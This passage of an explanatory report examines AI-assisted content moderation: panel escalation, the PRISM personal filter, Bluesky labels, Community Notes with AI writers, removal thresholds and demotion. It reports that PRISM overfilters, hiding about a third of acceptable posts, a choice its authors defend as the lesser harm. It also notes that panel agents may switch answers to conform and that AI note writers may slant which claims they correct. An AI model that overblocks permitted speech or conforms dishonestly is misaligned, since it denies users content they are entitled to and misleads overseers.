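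A platform could escalate every split vote, or only those with similar reasons. Suppose a reviewer spends two minutes on each post. The last column gives the maximum number of the roughly 250 high-disagreement posts that each choice could cover.

| What the platform escalates | Posts per 1,000 | Reviewer hours | Maximum high-disagreement posts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All split votes | 762 | 25.4 | 250 |
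| Split votes with similar reasons | 127 | 4.2 | 127 |
| All posts with similar reasons | 168 | 5.6 | 168 |

If every split vote went to a person, the system would decide fewer than a quarter of posts alone, and at most a third of the reviewed posts would be high-disagreement posts. Escalating only the 127 posts would cut the number reviewed by five-sixths, but even at best it would miss about half of the high-disagreement posts. Most of the missed posts would be among the other 635 split votes, whose average disagreement of 0.73 is not far below the escalated group's 0.81.

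It's also unclear which choice the published F1 of 0.59 describes, because the paper doesn't explain how it turns four states into the score behind its results. Escalating the 762 split votes would give an F1 of only 0.49, even if they included all 250 high-disagreement posts. A platform therefore can't use the published figure to predict its own reviewers' work. In the earlier test, Wawer and Chudziak reported that their method found 84.5% of high-disagreement posts, but only about 40% of the posts it flagged were high-disagreement, compared with 33% for random selection.

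The 635 posts set aside for more context also need further processing. The system might fetch the thread, which could show who "these people" are, or start another round of discussion, which the earlier paper also allows. Another round could end the split because some agents switched their answers to match the others, and the platform would then automate a decision that is still contested.

These counts don't predict the load on a real platform, because the sample was stratified and its proportions may not match those of ordinary posts. Suppose that only 100 of every 1,000 posts resemble the test sample and that the panel agrees on the other 900. Escalating all split votes would then send about 76 of the 1,000 posts to reviewers, and escalating only those with similar reasons would send about 13. On a service with ten million posts a day, reviewers would still see about 760,000 posts a day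 under the first policy and 130,000 under the second.

Cost is another reason to use the panel selectively, although comparing the agents' reasons adds little expense. Kath and colleagues describe systems that reserve large language models for grey areas such as sarcasm and cultural nuance, where smaller models do badly. A platform could likewise send the panel only the posts that a smaller model is unsure about. But if the smaller model is confidently wrong about posts in a dialect, those posts would never reach the panel.

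Escalation based on disagreement can't catch a mistake that all five agents on the panel make, so reviewers should also see a random sample of the posts on which the agents agreed. If they check 300 such posts and find no mistakes, the platform can be about 95% confident that the error rate among those posts is below 1%. The platform would need separate samples for different languages and communities, since a rare dialect might not appear among the 300.

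### When the reviewer also has a viewpoint

Escalation moves the decision to a person, who may also have a narrow view. Two researchers in the Bluesky study often disagreed about the posts that Gemma and Qwen judged differently. If a platform sends each contested post to one reviewer, the outcome could depend on who is on shift.

A platform could give the most consequential cases to several reviewers with different views and choose a rule for combining their votes as well. It should also record which part of the policy each reviewer relied on. If reviewers repeatedly split over whether a demand like "send every one of them back" counts as a call to exclude people, the platform can decide once and write the answer into its rules, so that later reviewers don't have to settle it post by post.

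## Giving users and communities a say

A panel or a reviewer makes one decision about the hostel post for everyone on the platform. If the post stays up, people who would rather not see it may come across it, and if it comes down, nobody can read it. A platform can instead let each user decide what to hide, or let communities write rules and run filters that other people can adopt. It can also leave the post up and add a correction beneath it if people who usually disagree with each other find the correction helpful.

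### A filter that learns from one user

Gajewska and colleagues' personal filter, PRISM, predicts whether a particular user would find a post hateful and, if so, hides it from that user alone. It keeps a profile of each user, with a separate threshold for each of ten features of a post, such as disrespect, insult, dehumanisation and violence. Someone with a low threshold for violence objects to even mild threats. New users start with the median thresholds of the population.

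When a post arrives, a manager agent reads it and calls on up to three expert agents. A "sociologist" looks for attacks on groups, a "linguist" for aggressive language, and a "psychologist" for threats and likely distress. The manager gives them a description of the user in both numbers and words. For example, it describes a threshold below 0.15 as "extremely sensitive". If the experts disagree, the manager can call another agent that uses the profile to simulate the user's reaction. A final agent combines the answers and decides whether to hide the post.

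PRISM then learns from what the user does. If the user flags a post, PRISM lowers every threshold $t$ that is above the post's score $s$ for that feature:

$$t_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha s,\qquad \alpha=0.1+0.2(1-\kappa)$$

Here κ is PRISM's confidence in the user's profile. It rises from 0 to 1 over the user's first 100 ratings, so early ratings count for more. For someone who has rated 20 posts, κ is 0.2 and α is 0.26. If that person flags the hostel post, which scores 0.4 for disrespect, a disrespect threshold of 0.6 falls to about 0.55. If the user does not flag a post that scores more than 0.1 above a threshold, the same formula raises that threshold.

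This rule has the odd side effect of lowering thresholds unrelated to the complaint. If the hostel post scores 0 for violence, flagging it would lower the user's violence threshold from 0.6 to about 0.44, a bigger drop than for disrespect.

### How much personalisation helped

Gajewska and colleagues tested PRISM on 100 annotators from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, chosen to range from very strict to very lenient. They treated each annotator's own labels as the correct answers for that person and measured performance with macro F1, the average of the F1 for hateful posts and the F1 for acceptable ones.

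| Filter | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| One universal filter for everyone | 61.8% |
| One agent with the user's profile | 74.5% |
| Full PRISM system | 81.5% |

Giving a single agent the user's profile added 12.7 points, and dividing the work among several agents added another 7. Most of the gain came from personalisation, which also takes less compute because it needs only one model call per post.

The full system missed only 2 of the 752 posts that users found hateful, but it hid 311 of the 950 that they accepted, or about a third. Gajewska and colleagues defend this balance by arguing that unwanted exposure usually does more harm than overcautious filtering. The annotators in the experiment had already rated every post, but in real use overfiltering might be hard to correct because users can't object to the loss of a post they never saw.

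The test may also have overstated how well the personalised versions work. Each annotator had labelled between 10 and 25 comments, and the 1,702 test judgements average 17 per annotator, so the main test probably reused judgements from which PRISM had built the profiles. In a separate experiment, Gajewska and colleagues held some judgements back, and both personalised versions beat the universal filter after learning from only two ratings. That is encouraging for new users, but two ratings reveal little about a person, so part of the advantage probably comes from a weak universal filter.

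PRISM's macro F1 is one point higher than that of BERTweet, the best of the older classifiers, which has 80.5%. The two systems did different tasks, so this difference doesn't show which would be better at either. Gajewska and colleagues took BERTweet's score from a 2023 paper by Antypas and Camacho-Collados and did not run BERTweet on their own test. The older classifiers were trained on a mixture of datasets and give one answer per comment, with no information about who is reading it. PRISM had to predict particular people's answers, using their earlier labels.

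### Middleware and Bluesky's labels

Few users will want to train a filter themselves. Researchers have long proposed middleware, a layer of independent services that users could choose from to rank or moderate what they see on a platform. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives examples such as a filter from a civil rights organisation, a fact-checking layer from a news outlet and a family-friendly version of a feed. Supporters also hope that middleware would make it harder for governments to suppress speech by pressuring a few large companies. But more organisations would handle users' data, someone would have to pay for the servers, and people might tire of choosing.

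Bluesky has put much of this into practice. Its own moderation service labels posts for everyone by default, and users can add labelling services run by others. As *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains, users can combine several services and choose what each label does, such as hiding a post or covering it with a warning. A refugee charity could label the hostel post as hostile to asylum seekers. Its subscribers could then hide the post, while everyone else would see it as before.

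Bluesky itself increasingly labels posts instead of removing them. It reports applying 16.49 million labels in 2025, three times as many as in 2024, while account removals only doubled (Bluesky, 2026). Automated systems applied 95% of the labels, mostly to sexual images. People applied all the "rude" and "intolerant" labels, which depend more on viewpoint. Bluesky labelled posts or accounts as rude about 295,000 times and made about 32,000 removals under the same part of its rules.

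Letting users choose what to do with labelled posts helps little if the labels are missing or late. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 labelled posts and 1,000 random ones. They agreed with 84% of the labels, but in the random sample they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as Bluesky had labelled. The median delay before a post was labelled was 7.1 seconds for pornography and 8.4 days for rudeness. Someone who chooses to hide rude posts will still see many of them, because the label usually comes after most people have read the post.

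Independent labellers could fill these gaps, but their reach appears small. Singh and colleagues point out that users have to subscribe to them. Likes give a rough idea of their popularity. In March 2025, a joke labeller that assigns users a character class from tabletop role-playing games topped a list reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, with 30,771 likes. Bluesky had more than 25 million users by then, so this was only about one like for every thousand users.

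Bluesky set aside only $10,000 to support independent labellers, in grants of $500 each, and was no longer taking applications as of 2025, according to its *Labeling Services Microgrants*.

Custom feeds, which select and rank posts, have been far more popular than labellers. Bluesky had over 45 million users and more than 100,000 custom feeds by September 2026, according to Zhou and colleagues, who interviewed 24 people who make feeds and two who build feed-making tools. The feeds depend on unpaid hobbyists, who receive little feedback and can't see detailed data on how people use their feeds. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a single tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of custom feeds in 2024, so an open system can still depend heavily on one supplier.

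### When a community's rules become a prompt

Many forums and chat servers already govern themselves through volunteers who write the rules, change them as the community changes and argue about hard cases. A language model seems to suit these communities well, because a small forum can turn its rules into a policy prompt without training a classifier. A support group for refugees could tell the model to remove the hostel post, while a forum for local politics could tell it to leave the post up.

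Neumann and colleagues argue that this could weaken the community's control even if its members still write the rules. Moderators learn what a rule means by applying it, and they use that knowledge when the community revises it. If a model applies the rules, the moderators gradually lose that expertise. Moderators may also keep the prompt secret so that people can't find ways around it, which would leave members arguing about published rules that differ from the instructions the model receives. Like a platform, a community might also reword its rules to suit the model, possibly again whenever the developer releases a new version.

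These are reasoned predictions, as Neumann and colleagues did not observe communities that had adopted such prompts. The risks depend on how much moderation a community hands over to a model. If a model handled obvious spam, volunteers who had been too tired to discuss hard cases might have time for them. Neumann and colleagues recommend testing how changes to a prompt affect decisions, telling members how the system works, and using models only to assist people who remain responsible for the decision. A community could also have its moderators judge a random sample of posts before seeing the model's answer. This would keep them in practice and show where the model has begun to apply a rule differently than they do.

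### Notes that need agreement across a divide

With separate filters and communities, people don't have to settle their disagreements. Community Notes, on X, is instead meant to find corrections that people on both sides accept. Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if its score is high enough.

The score is not an average of the ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes the model at the core of the system, which predicts the rating that user $u$ will give to note $n$:

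$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

The overall mean is $\mu$, and the user intercept $i_u$ is how generously that user tends to rate notes. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale that the model infers from past ratings. In practice, this scale runs roughly from the political left to the right. If a user and a note are on the same side, the product $f_u f_n$ is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note intercept $i_n$ is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for generosity and political agreement. A note appears only if its $i_n$ is at least 0.40, its $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

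Suppose $\mu$ is 0.4, every user is equally generous ($i_u=0$), and users on the right have a factor of +1 while users on the left have a factor of −1. With many ratings, four notes would score roughly as follows.

| Ratings from the right | Ratings from the left | Note intercept | Note factor | Intercept high enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | All 1 | 0.60 | 0 | Yes |
| All 1 | All 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | No |
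| All 1 | All 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | No |
| All 1 | None | 0.10 | 0.50 | No |

In the third row, the intercept and factor must fit a rating of 1 from the right (0.4 + 0.10 + 0.50) and a rating of 0 from the left (0.4 + 0.10 − 0.50). In the model, political agreement accounts for most of the right's enthusiasm.

An intercept of 0.60 with a factor of 0 would fit the ratings in the last row just as well. But the model is fitted with a penalty on large values, and the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors (0.15 compared with 0.03). The total penalty is therefore smallest when the factor makes up five times as much of the missing 0.60 as the intercept does, and a thousand more supporters on the right would not change this split.

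The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. It acts like about nine extra ratings that pull each note's intercept towards zero. In the example, a note that both sides unanimously support would have an intercept of only 0.32 after ten ratings and would pass 0.40 after eighteen. This protects the system from small groups of friends who rate each other's notes, but it also slows the system down. Laprevotte reports that X shows about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Of about 530,000 unpublished notes that passed every other core test, a third would have appeared if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had, but many never did.

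Laprevotte proposes showing a note once it matches or beats several notes that X has already published on each of eight measures of evidence, including support and opposition from each side. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published three-quarters of the notes that X had published and 35,945 others. Sampled raters found the additions about as good as the notes that only X's system had published. When both systems published a note, the new rule did so a median of only 0.9 hours sooner.

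Requiring agreement doesn't prevent manipulation. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, used simulated raters and found that the algorithm suppresses a substantial share of helpful notes. Laprevotte adds that in these simulations a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could block the notes it targeted. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) attribute part of the weakness to the model giving careless and careful raters equal influence after it has allowed for ideology. They propose estimating how closely each rater's judgements match the quality of notes. Like weighting the agents on a panel, this could improve accuracy, but it requires a way to decide who has judged well.

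The formula also reduces viewpoint to one scale. If most disagreements on X follow party politics, the model will favor notes supported by both left and right. Asylum seekers or speakers of a minority dialect may share a view that doesn't fall on that scale, and a note can succeed without support from any of them.

Meta built its own system from the same idea. According to Laprevotte, the system published 6% of proposed notes, and Meta judged it too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

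### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has allowed outside developers to run AI accounts that propose Community Notes, but only human contributors can rate the notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's parent company, describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). To ration raters' attention, the company lets AI accounts with better scores propose more notes. An account's score is the number of its recent notes that raters accepted minus the number they rejected, divided by its total number of recent notes. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

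The largest AI writer is the company's own Community Writer. It predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note, drafts notes with two versions of the Grok model, and discards drafts that other models predict will fail. After proposing a note, it monitors the ratings and may delete the note after as few as three. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using 22% of contributors' ratings.

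AI writers have clearly increased coverage. The number of notes that X shows each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Of the posts with a successful note in June, 42% had notes only from AI, and many of these would probably have had none without it. In contrast, 30% had notes only from people. The Community Writer missed some of these posts because of its filters. X's largest feed of candidate posts included 73% of the posts on which people had written successful notes, but only 56% remained after the Community Writer filtered out posts as unpromising.

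AI writers have also become faster. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. On posts that received both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's, largely because X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had questioned it. By June, the Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts where it and another writer had both proposed notes. But notes still have to wait for ratings. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, found a median wait for a verdict of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

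The two studies seem to disagree about whether AI or human notes are better. R Street Institute, an American think tank, found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes, while Li and Bakker found that it showed 13% of their AI writer's notes and 18% of human notes. R Street Institute compared all notes, including human notes on obscure posts that few people rated. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, but the AI's later notes received about half as many ratings. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 compared with 0.18).

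Li and Bakker's ratings also provide the most direct evidence on slant. On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all called a larger share of the AI notes helpful than of the human notes. In an analysis that allowed for differences between notes and between raters, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) than human notes among centrist and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. The choice of sources may be one reason for the gap. R Street Institute found that AI notes often cite outlets such as Reuters, the BBC and Snopes, which some conservatives distrust. Neither study tested this explanation.

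AI writers are worse than human writers at deciding whether a post needs a note. Of the "not helpful" ratings that AI notes received, 51% included the complaint that the note was unnecessary, compared with 42% for human notes. One AI note correctly explained the origin of a cartoon character, but the post was a joke.

A slant could also arise from which posts a writer chooses to correct, and the rating system would not catch it. Raters judge one note at a time, so a writer that corrected mostly one party's false claims could have every note approved if each was accurate and neutral. The imbalance might be fair if that party made more false claims, which the earlier study of notes on Republicans' and Democrats' posts suggests can happen. But these comparisons of AI and human notes measure how raters received the notes, not how often each writer corrects each party.

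This matters more as fewer writers produce more of the notes. Eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes that the public saw each day, according to an early count reported by the Columbia Journalism Review. By the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of visible notes, according to the news site Indicator, which also found that their languages and topics reflected how their operators had set them up. X's human raters can still veto any note, but they can only rate notes that have been written. If the main AI writers all overlook the same kind of false claim, only human contributors can correct it, and Indicator reports that the number of people and accounts writing notes each month fell by 8.4% in 2025.

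### Who does the work, and who stays exposed

Personal filters can shift work onto the people who suffer most from abuse. PRISM learns what to hide when a user flags hateful posts, so these people have to read and flag a lot of abuse before the filter works well for them. Gajewska and colleagues recognise this danger. They propose that the platform keep responsibility for basic safety and hide severely toxic posts unless a user opts out, leaving personal settings for cases that depend on context. They also suggest that users subscribe to profiles maintained by organisations they trust. That would spare individuals much of the work, but the organisations would need funding, and Bluesky's grants to labelling services were only $500 each.

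A filter could also leave people hearing only from others who think like them. Someone who hides every harsh post about the hostel may never learn that the neighbours are angry, or why. PRISM's tests would not detect this problem, because they measure how well the filter matches the user's taste. A filter that hid all serious criticism of asylum policy would score perfectly for a user who had labelled all such criticism hateful.

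But a private filter restricts the speaker much less than removal does, because people have always been free to ignore a speaker and the post stays available to anyone else who wants to read it. A platform can also reduce the isolation by covering posts with a warning instead of hiding them, and by occasionally asking users whether they would have wanted to see a covered post. Their answers would also help correct an overcautious filter.

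Filters are least able to prevent harm to people other than the reader. If someone posts a hostel worker's home address, the worker gains nothing by hiding the post, because the danger comes from people who can still see it. Labels can also cause such harm. The software developer Simon Willison describes a Bluesky labeller that tags people with the private school they attended, including those who had scholarships. Only its subscribers see the tags. Some of the people tagged were unhappy about it, but declining to subscribe doesn't stop subscribers from seeing their tags.

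A community note does reach other readers, and Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. But Laprevotte cites earlier research that found about 80% of a post's engagement happened before a note appeared. Notes are also designed for misleading claims, so one could correct a false crime figure in a post about the hostel but could not make a threat against the residents safe to leave up.

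The choice of method should therefore depend partly on who would be harmed. If the hostel post merely offends some readers, they can hide it for themselves without removing it for others. If it is likely to lead to attacks on the residents, the platform needs a decision that applies to everyone, as it does where the law requires removal. People who disagree about the post often disagree about whether it is merely offensive or likely to lead to attacks, and letting each of them choose a filter cannot settle that.

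## Choosing thresholds and actions when acceptable speech is at risk

If the hostel post needs one decision for everyone, the platform must decide how sure to be before acting and whether removal is the right action. Both choices depend on how bad a wrongful removal is compared with a missed violation.

### Deriving the threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that a post breaks the rules. Removing the post has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{wrongful}}$, because the post may be acceptable. Leaving it up has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{missed}}$. Removal is therefore the better choice when

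$$p>\frac{C_{\text{wrongful}}}{C_{\text{wrongful}}+C_{\text{missed}}}$$

Someone who thinks a wrongful removal is three times as bad as a miss gets a threshold of 0.75. Someone who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful removal gets 0.20. If both accept that the hostel post has a 62% chance of breaking the rule, the first would leave it up and the second would remove it. A better classifier would end their disagreement only if it moved the probability below 0.20 or above 0.75.

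A single threshold for every rule is hard to defend, because missing a death threat is worse than missing an insult. A threshold that is too low or too high can also limit free expression. ECNL points out that wrongful removals discourage people from discussing sensitive subjects, and that abuse left online drives its targets into silence.

*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) describes a threshold that starts at 0.7 and falls when harm across the whole platform rises above a reference level. The formula justifies lowering the threshold if each missed violation now does more harm, for instance during a riot. If violations have only become more common, an accurate $p$ will already have risen, so lowering the threshold as well would count the same change twice.

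### When a score is not a probability

The formula works only if a score of 0.75 means that about 75% of posts with that score break the rules. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested this on about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks, half of them harmful. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, and they made very different mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones.

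Hu corrected the overconfidence by dividing each model's log odds by a number called a temperature, which reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At 9.0, a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.62. The correction never moves a score across 0.5, so it doesn't change which posts a platform removes if its threshold is 0.5. If the threshold is 0.75, the correction can keep up a post that would otherwise be removed.

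Even a calibrated score can overstate the probability of a violation if violations are rarer on the platform than in the test set. If half the test items break the rules, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an item does. If only 1% of a platform's posts break the rules, and they otherwise resemble the test items, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. A platform therefore has to calibrate its model on a random sample of its own posts.

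### One million posts

Suppose that 1% of one million posts break the rules, and that a system catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It removes 9,000 violating posts and 19,800 acceptable ones, so more than two-thirds of its removals are mistakes. Even a 2% error rate produces this many mistakes because it applies to 990,000 acceptable posts.

Suppose also that raising the threshold would cut the share of violations caught to 40% and the share of acceptable posts wrongly flagged to 0.1%. The table gives the less serious mistake a weight of 1.

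| Setting | Wrongful removals | Missed violations | Cost if wrongful removal is 3 times as bad | Cost if a miss is 4 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Low threshold | 19,800 | 1,000 | 60,400 | 23,800 |
| High threshold | 990 | 6,000 | 8,970 | 24,990 |

The person who worries more about wrongful removals prefers the high threshold, and would rather have no moderation than the low one. The person who worries more about misses slightly prefers the low threshold. The two settings differ on 23,810 posts, of which 5,000 (21%) break the rules. That share is slightly above the second person's threshold of 0.20 and far below the first person's 0.75.

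Real systems can do worse than the invented one. ECNL cites a 2024 test of a language model that passed 92.3% of acceptable content but caught only 43.1% of violations. On the same million posts, it would wrongly flag about 76,000 acceptable posts and catch about 4,300 violations.

Some teams set limits on each kind of mistake instead of assigning costs. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) treats missed hate as the more serious error, so it allows a system to miss 5% of hateful posts and wrongly flag 10% of the others. These limits look fairly close, but they can allow far more wrongful flags than misses when hateful posts are rare. At a violation rate of 1%, they would permit 500 misses and 99,000 wrongful flags per million posts.

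A limit on the share of removals that are wrong is easier to interpret. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, calculate that one million removals with 99% precision still include about 10,000 mistakes. They also propose a way to check such a limit without a new sample. If a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, but reverses 4.7% of them on appeal without new evidence, it has probably broken its promise. The reversal rate is only a minimum estimate of the error rate, because many users never appeal and the platform's own reviewers may share the original mistake.

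### Actions short of removal

A platform doesn't have to choose between removing a post and ignoring it.

| Action | Can the platform undo it? | Does the speaker know? | Effect on readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Yes, but the discussion may have moved on | Yes, if the platform sends a notice | Nobody can read the post |
| Reduced reach | Yes, but the lost views don't return | Often not | Fewer people come across the post |
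| Warning label | Yes, with little lasting loss | Yes, if the label is public | Readers can decide whether to look |
| Added context | Yes, with little lasting loss | Yes | Readers see the post and a response to it |
| No action | The platform can still act later | There is nothing to know | The people attacked see the post too |

The best experimental evidence on reduced reach comes from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials with 100,000 users each, in which Nextdoor hid offensive content from half of them. In the first, in 2022, it hid comments only after someone had reported them, which cut views of offensive comments by 12%. In the second, which began in 2023, it scored content as soon as people posted it, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%.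 Neither trial found a significant change in how often people visited, how much they posted or how much offensive content they wrote.

Hiding offensive posts therefore keeps readers from seeing them, but there is no sign that it makes readers participate more or behave better. The trials provide little evidence of how it harms speakers. Nextdoor randomly selected readers rather than authors, so a hidden post still reached everyone outside the test group.

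Removing comments may change commenters' behaviour more than filtering them does. Grüning and Katsaros cite a Facebook study in which commenters were less likely to post similar comments after a removal, while filtering had no significant effect. Facebook told commenters about removals, so the notice may have mattered as much as the removal.

A post with added context keeps most of its audience. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compared 6,757 posts that received a Community Note with combinations of similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. Notes cut later reposts by nearly half but later views by only 13.5%. Over a post's whole life, they reduced reposts by 11.6% and views by 5.5%. This small effect on views limits the harm to the speaker when a note is mistaken, but it also means that a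 correct note does little to limit how many people see the post.

Other estimates of the effect of notes vary widely. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one analysis in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61% and a later one, by the same researchers, that found no effect on engagement. It also cites an experiment in which people of differing politics trusted notes that gave context more than they trusted bare warnings such as "Checked by fact-checkers". This suggests that a label should include the reason it was applied. Correction doesn't seem to deter authors from posting misleading content again, though, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

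For offensive opinions, the added context can be a reply instead of a correction. *The Pin of Shame* (2025) studies content creators who pin an abusive comment to the top of the page so that others can respond to it. It cites an experiment in which bystanders judged silent deletion of sexist content less fair than visible counter-speech. But the bystanders weren't the people under attack, who might not want the insult displayed so prominently.

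### When a milder action suits a split panel

The cost formula also applies to milder actions. Suppose a warning label burdens an acceptable post a tenth as much as removal would, and leaves 60% of a violating post's harm in place. Comparing the expected costs of all three options gives these ranges of $p$.

| Values | No action | Label | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removal is 3 times as bad | Below 0.43 | 0.43 to 0.82 | Above 0.82 |
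| A miss is 4 times as bad | Below 0.06 | 0.06 to 0.27 | Above 0.27 |

Adding a label option raises both removal thresholds, from 0.75 to 0.82 and from 0.20 to 0.27, because removal now has to beat a less harmful alternative. At 0.62, the two people disagree less about the hostel post than they did before, but one would label it and the other would still remove it.

A warning label works best for a split panel when the agents agree on what the post means, the likely harm falls on people who read it, and a warning would prevent much of that harm. Labels and personal filters do little to reduce the harm from a post that reveals a home address or makes a credible threat. A 3–2 vote shouldn't go into the formula as a probability of 60%, because the agents' prompts may have determined most of the votes in advance.

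The wording of a label also matters. A platform that labels a post "hate speech" is stating a verdict the panel didn't reach. It can instead let readers know what to expect with a label such as "This post contains a harsh statement about asylum seekers."

Milder actions can also increase the total burden on speech. In the example, the person who worries about wrongful removals would leave a post at 0.50 alone if removal were the only option, but would label it if labels were available. If a platform removes 20,000 acceptable posts and then starts demoting another 200,000, it restricts more acceptable speech than before.

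### Why hidden demotion still burdens speech

If a platform demotes a post so that it reaches only a tenth of its usual audience, the speaker loses most of the audience that removal would take away. The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* (2025), which summarises a discussion among the group's members, calls what is at stake "freedom of reach". A speaker who doesn't know about the demotion can't appeal or rephrase the post in response.

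When a platform demotes a post because a model rates it as close to breaking a rule, it penalises the speaker for what they said. The usual defence is that nobody has a right to be recommended and every feed has to rank some posts below others. This is a fair point about ranking by relevance or interest, but it is weaker for this kind of demotion. Demoting posts without notice is easier to justify for spam, because a notice would help spammers get around the filter.

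Secrecy also makes accusations of bias hard to settle. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) recorded hourly view counts in April 2026 for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts on opposite sides of three political disputes. Repeated counts of one video are not independent evidence, but when the paper treated all 556,946 hourly records as independent, TikTok appeared to suppress one side, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. The difference disappeared when the paper compared accounts instead.

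The result makes a moderate or large penalty on one side's accounts unlikely in this sample, but it can't rule out a small penalty or the demotion of individual posts. Ibrahim and Girmay also cite a survey of Americans who believed a platform had secretly demoted them; 44% had inferred it from a drop in engagement. Such beliefs, correct or not, change what people post. Speakers have less reason to guess if a platform tells them about each demotion and publishes the totals.

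### The dispute over neutrality

A platform that has decided how much weight to give each kind of error and which actions to take may still want to call its rules neutral. Two posts show what neutrality could mean. In one, a user quotes a racist slur from a politician's speech in order to condemn it. In the other, a user writes, "Everyone who votes for that party is a coward."

One position is that rules can target conduct regardless of viewpoint. A rule against attacking people with slurs would leave the quotation up, because its author doesn't use the slur to attack anyone. A rule on insults could treat voters of every party alike, and testers could check this with matched pairs. But the quotation is acceptable only because of the speaker's attitude to the slur, which a moderator has to infer. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy allows slurs in posts that condemn or report them if the intention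 is clear, but warns that Meta may remove the post if it isn't.

A platform could avoid judging intentions by banning the word outright. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* rules for advertisers prohibit slurs "in any context". This treats all speakers alike, but it blocks critics who quote a slur as well as racists who use it. A test of surface wording has a similar problem. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) includes a criterion under which text is unsafe if sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. Under this criterion, a detailed condemnation that repeats the slur might be judged unsafe even if a brief quotation would pass.

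The opposing position is that every definition of harm reflects values. Meta's general policy lists religion as a protected characteristic but not political affiliation, so it prohibits calling the members of a religion cowards but can allow the same insult against a party's voters. Democracies' need for harsh political criticism is a good reason for this distinction, but it is also a judgement about which speech matters. Deciding which words count as slurs, and whether condemning a slur excuses repeating it, also requires a judgement about harm.

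Meta's treatment of the hostel post depends on similar choices. Its policy protects asylum seekers from the most severe attacks, such as comparisons to animals, but it bans calls to exclude people only when they are targeted for a protected characteristic such as national origin, and immigration status is not one. "Send every one of them back" would probably stay up if "them" means asylum seekers, and might come down if it means people of one nationality.

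These choices caused a public dispute when Meta revised the policy in January 2025. Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) reported that the new exceptions allowed attacks on women and on gay, transgender and immigrant people that the policy still prohibited against other groups. For example, users may allege mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. Meta said it wanted to leave room for political and religious debate. The Intercept (2025) quoted a content moderation scholar who called the idea that the new rules were more neutral "a farce and a lie".

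The objection is right about the content of rules, but enforcement doesn't have to be partisan. A platform can make a contestable decision to permit insults based on politics, then apply it equally to voters on the left and the right. Claims of neutrality are most credible when they are about how rules are applied, because outsiders can test them.

A platform may also adopt a viewpoint openly. A political party's forum could remove insults to its voters and leave up insults to its rivals' voters. A support group could ban even quoted slurs because its members came to get away from them, while an anti-racism group might want to keep them up as evidence. As with the strict religious forum, such rules are defensible if users know about them and have real alternatives. The case is weaker for a very large network because its users may have fewer alternatives.

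American constitutional law gives platforms considerable freedom to take this approach. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could moderate. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court majority treated the selection and arrangement of posts in a feed as protected expression and wrote, as quoted by Lawfare, that a government may not alter those choices "in supposed pursuit of better expressive balance". The Court did not finally decide whether the two laws were constitutional, and political pressure has continued. In August 2026, MediaPost's *FTC Mulls Crackdown On YouTube Content Moderation* reported that the Federal Trade Commission was considering suing YouTube for removing users' videos.

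### A panel seat for free expression

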